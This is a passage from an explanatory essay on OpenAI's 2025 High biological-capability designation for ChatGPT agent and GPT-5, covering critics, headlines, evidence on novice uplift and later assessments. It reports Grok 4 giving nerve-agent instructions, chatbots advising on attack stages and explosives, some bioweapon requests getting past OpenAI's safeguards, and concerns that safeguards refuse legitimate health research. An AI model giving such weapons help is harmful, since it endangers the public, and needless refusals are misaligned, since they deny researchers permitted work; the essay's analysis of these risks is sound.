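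Its example was xAI, which had released Grok 4 a week earlier without publishing any safety information. Testers then found that the model would give detailed instructions for making two nerve agents. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it "reckless". Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities. xAI hadn't published the results, so outsiders couldn't judge them.

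This argument is strong because it holds even if OpenAI's safeguards have no faults, since an attacker can try another company's model if ChatGPT refuses. Transformer added that companies such as Meta were releasing powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download, and that these models were impossible to make safe.

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) classifies what OpenAI's framework demands, requests or merely allows. It finds that the framework requests tests of a few risks but demands none. Under the framework, the chief executive decides whether tests happen, who runs them and what resources they get.

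OpenAI's best reply is its conduct. In July it could have released the agent under the old safeguards because it scored about as well as o3, and critics could not easily have shown that this broke its policy. Instead, OpenAI took on the burden of stronger safeguards. The board can also reverse the chief executive's decision. But the paper is about what the framework guarantees, and OpenAI's good conduct on two occasions doesn't guarantee that it will act the same way next time.

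ChatGPT agent also had some outside testing before its release. UK AISI's test attacks led to fixes, which the publication Transformer believed was the first time a government body had directly made a model safer. But the institute could do this only because OpenAI gave it access.

Shakeel Hashim of Transformer returned to the point in April 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. In *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, he accepted that the model might be perfectly safe but objected that the public was "at the mercy of a private company grading its own homework". He thought neither OpenAI nor Anthropic should have the final say on releases.

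### How the headlines changed the claim

Reporters had to condense OpenAI's awkward statement that it lacked definitive evidence of a dangerous ability but would act as though the ability existed.

In June, before either launch, headlines were still tentative, such as eWeek's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons*. In July, Fortune's headline for Nolan's article presented it as fact that the agent "has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development". IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk* changed OpenAI's "treat" to "classify" and high capability to high risk. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) went further by describing an effect on the world.

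These headlines left out the uncertainty. They also left out that High describes a model without its safeguards, a version no customer could use. The second omission probably matters more to an ordinary reader. OpenAI had concluded that the released product was safe enough, which is nearly the opposite of "raises bioterror risk."

The articles were generally better than their headlines. Nolan reported both the missing evidence and the safeguards. Semafor wrote that OpenAI was "treating" the model as High and taking precautions, although its example of the danger, "designing a virus", fits the Critical level better than High.

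An editor could reasonably have chosen the Fortune headline after reading posts in which OpenAI's own staff used the word "classified" and Barak wrote that "the risk is very real". But "OpenAI can't rule out that ChatGPT agent could help make bioweapons" would have been more accurate and hardly longer.

### A quieter reaction to GPT-5

GPT-5's High biological capability designation seems to have drawn much less comment than ChatGPT agent's, even though far more people could use GPT-5. OpenAI first offered the agent to paying subscribers, while one of its employees wrote that the company was launching GPT-5 to 700 million people. But most of those users' questions would have gone to GPT-5's fast model, which didn't have the designation.

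The High label was no longer new when GPT-5 was released, and there was much else to discuss. Mowshowitz's long review, *GPT-5s Are Alive* (2025), was mostly about errors, flattery, benchmarks and the confusing set of model names. He took the High safeguards as "a given" and found that the biological test results had hardly changed.

He was more interested in the API. He read OpenAI's rules for identifying end users as an admission that unlimited access, with no way to track who was asking, had become an unacceptable risk. He thought the red-teaming results were pretty good, as long as each failed attempt risked being flagged and new accounts were hard to get.

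Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticized the company for testing GPT-5 less rigorously than the much weaker open-weight models it released the same week. OpenAI had made a "bio max" version of those models, with extra training meant to bring out as much dangerous biological ability as possible. Adler wrote that OpenAI had the data to do the same with GPT-5 and chose not to. He suggested that this might be one reason it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 had reached High capability.

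OpenAI has a reasonable answer to part of this. Anyone can download an open-weight model and retrain it, so the company needed to know what a hostile user might produce, whereas GPT-5's customers never receive its weights. Mowshowitz understood the distinction but still wanted OpenAI to run the test on GPT-5, at the latest before letting customers fine-tune it.

Adler's point about evidence still holds despite this reply. The helpful-only version of gpt-5-thinking scored lower than the ordinary one on SecureBio's human pathogen test, so removing refusals clearly didn't bring out everything the model knew. Further training in biology might have brought out more. A higher score wouldn't have proved that novices benefit, but it would have given OpenAI a better idea of how far the model was from the threshold.

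### Was the label too late?

Some critics thought that if ChatGPT agent deserved a High label in July, earlier models probably had too. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticizes OpenAI for saying its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices without explaining how it reached that conclusion or which results would have changed it. By then, OpenAI's models matched or beat experts on several of the tests the company reported.

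The best evidence for this view comes from SecureBio, whose virology test o3 took in spring 2025. Jasper Götting, a researcher there, told Transformer that his team was initially shocked by how easily o3 beat expert virologists on questions meant to require hands-on experience. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, published in February 2026, he came to think that people call such knowledge "tacit" because, unlike a language model, they can't hold so many scattered facts in their heads without years of practice.

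If Götting is right, o3 already had some of the know-how that novices were expected to fail without. But he was explaining the result, and the article doesn't quote him as saying that OpenAI acted too late.

The strongest reply came later, when the Active Site trial found no large benefit for novices. That result makes OpenAI's April judgement on o3 look defensible. But gpt-5-thinking and o3 had similar scores, so it would be hard for OpenAI to defend the April decision with the trial without weakening its case for the August one.

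### Do chatbots add much?

The opposite criticism is that the label makes chatbots look more important to biological weapons than they are. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a December 2024 research review by contributors from universities such as Stanford and MIT and the AI companies Cohere and Mistral AI, makes this case most systematically. According to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, an essay that disagrees with the review, it essentially concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk.

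*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes the steps from a harmful intention to an idea, then to biological data such as a genome, a live agent, growth and testing, and release. Help with one step achieves little if the attacker fails at the next. This is a good reason to be wary of written benchmarks, which mostly test the early steps. Some contributors work for companies that sell language models, so they have an interest in the conclusion. The review also predates o3 and ChatGPT agent.

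The essay replies that things changed quickly afterwards. It cites a New York Times investigation that obtained transcripts of publicly available chatbots giving clear advice on several stages of an attack. The transcripts show that the models answered, but not that the advice would have worked or that a novice could have followed it.

Two biosecurity researchers interviewed by Transformer raised a different doubt, about whether a lack of knowledge is what prevents attacks. Steph Batalis, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, too few to tell whether knowledge is the barrier. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, said most people don't want to commit terrorism. The United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine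 a year, yet its deadliest modern biological attack, the 2001 anthrax letters, killed five people.

This record does not rule out a serious danger from a model that really did make novices capable. At that rate, about 240,000 people earned such a PhD in the 24 years after the letters, and none is known to have carried out a deadlier attack. By the rule used earlier for trials with no successes, the true rate of attackers among them could still be as high as about 3 in 240,000, or 1 in 80,000. If a model gave the same abilities to 10 million people who were equally inclined to attack, there could be as many as 125 attackers at that rate, or none. The record provides no evidence that any current model makes novices capable.

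The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that University of Cambridge research found Boko Haram militants using several chatbots, including ChatGPT, for combat operations and for designing explosive devices. Those uses don't require living cells, so they are a poor guide to how much a chatbot would help someone work with a pathogen.

Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer spoke to worried more about skilled people than novices. They thought a disgruntled virologist with AI help was more likely to succeed than an untrained person. This is awkward for OpenAI because its High threshold is about novices, although it designed its safeguards with experts in mind too.

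*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the research organisation GovAI, examines one narrow scenario, in which a single person or very small group engineers a virus to start an epidemic. It treats anthrax attacks and state programmes as separate problems. The paper identifies three technical barriers that currently make such an epidemic attack very unlikely, and proposes specific AI capabilities that would signal that a barrier was weakening. Developers could use this method to say in advance which results would worry them, something AI Lab Watch had found missing from OpenAI's card.

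None of these researchers gives much reason to remove the safeguards. Manheim and Batalis both thought that most of the useful work on biological risk has nothing to do with AI, and Batalis favoured closing basic gaps first, such as the lack of mandatory screening of DNA orders. But Manheim also proposed leaving the microbiology of infectious diseases out of the training data, a much blunter measure than OpenAI's filters. Götting argued for layering many imperfect defences.

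### Was it publicity?

The suspicion that OpenAI's warnings about dangerous capabilities also served as advertising came mainly from commentators. eWeek pointed out that OpenAI's June post on biology appeared a day after the company accepted a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense. In July, a reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter wondered whether the safeguards were "safety-washing" that would not stop anyone moderately determined.

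The timing is weak evidence. A month later, Transformer reported that the department had also awarded contracts worth up to the same amount to Google, Anthropic and xAI. xAI won its contract without publishing any safety information about its new model, so a company evidently didn't need to issue a public warning about biology to win one.

Mowshowitz thought people could at least imagine that Anthropic was being paranoid or trying to sell something, but he didn't find that plausible of OpenAI, seemingly because it had more to lose from frustrating its customers. The Wall Street Journal's July 2026 reporting gives this some support. According to The Decoder's summary, executives told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often because they might block health researchers. If so, the commercial pressure was towards fewer restrictions, and the label worked against it. OpenAI could still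 have enjoyed the publicity, but the safeguards had drawbacks for the company and, in outside tests, stopped most of what people tried, which counts against the accusation that the label was marketing.

### Assessments from 2026

The Wall Street Journal's report also brought the GPT-5 designation back into the news. Business Today's *OpenAI's GPT 5 was labelled a high risk AI model* and The Decoder both described the label as the result of internal testing. OpenAI had announced it on the day GPT-5 launched, though readers could easily have taken it for a secret. The two summaries differ on what the finding was. The Decoder wrote that GPT-5 could help people with limited education "create biological hazards", while Business Today made the much weaker claim that they could use it to generate responses about such hazards.

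The report is nonetheless the closest thing to evidence of how well the safeguards worked in public use. Hundreds of people reportedly asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons or poisons. OpenAI's systems blocked most of the requests, according to Business Today, but some got through. OpenAI suspended the accounts but didn't report any of the incidents to the authorities, and the law didn't require it to. It had reserved that step for extreme cases, so it presumably judged that none of these qualified. Neither summary mentions anyone making a weapon, and some of the users may have just been curious.

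NTI's view had become more mixed by the spring of 2026. In its *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), several experts complained that the field had produced many test results without first agreeing how much risk was acceptable. They argued that test results can't be turned into policy without such limits. This criticism applies directly to the 2025 decisions, in which OpenAI acted on results it never called alarming. Interviewees also told NTI that safeguards often get in the way of legitimate work.

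Even NTI blurred the difference between treating a model as High capability and classifying it as such. It wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had both "classified" their April 2026 models at a level that means they could meaningfully help users with some technical background, but OpenAI was still applying its label as a precaution.

Stephen Turner, a scientist writing in The Conversation, argued that the danger was growing because AI was making biological engineering accessible to more people. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports his main example, in which GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. Those experiments relied on the equipment of a specialised company, Ginkgo Bioworks. NTI's experts noted that such laboratories can automate particular procedures but still can't handle the range of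 tasks a human researcher does. A novice working alone would lack both the equipment and the researcher's range of skills.

By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all vetted users for access to advanced capabilities and monitored accounts, The Irish Times reported. Teran had hoped in 2025 that such measures would become standard practice, and at these three companies they largely had. Even so, executives and biosecurity experts told the newspaper that biology might be the next field after cybersecurity to need securing. Jason Hausenloy, policy lead at the Center for AI Safety, which develops virology benchmarks, anticipated a disruptive AI incident involving biology within a year, possibly even a large-scale bioweapon attack, but gave no probability for either.
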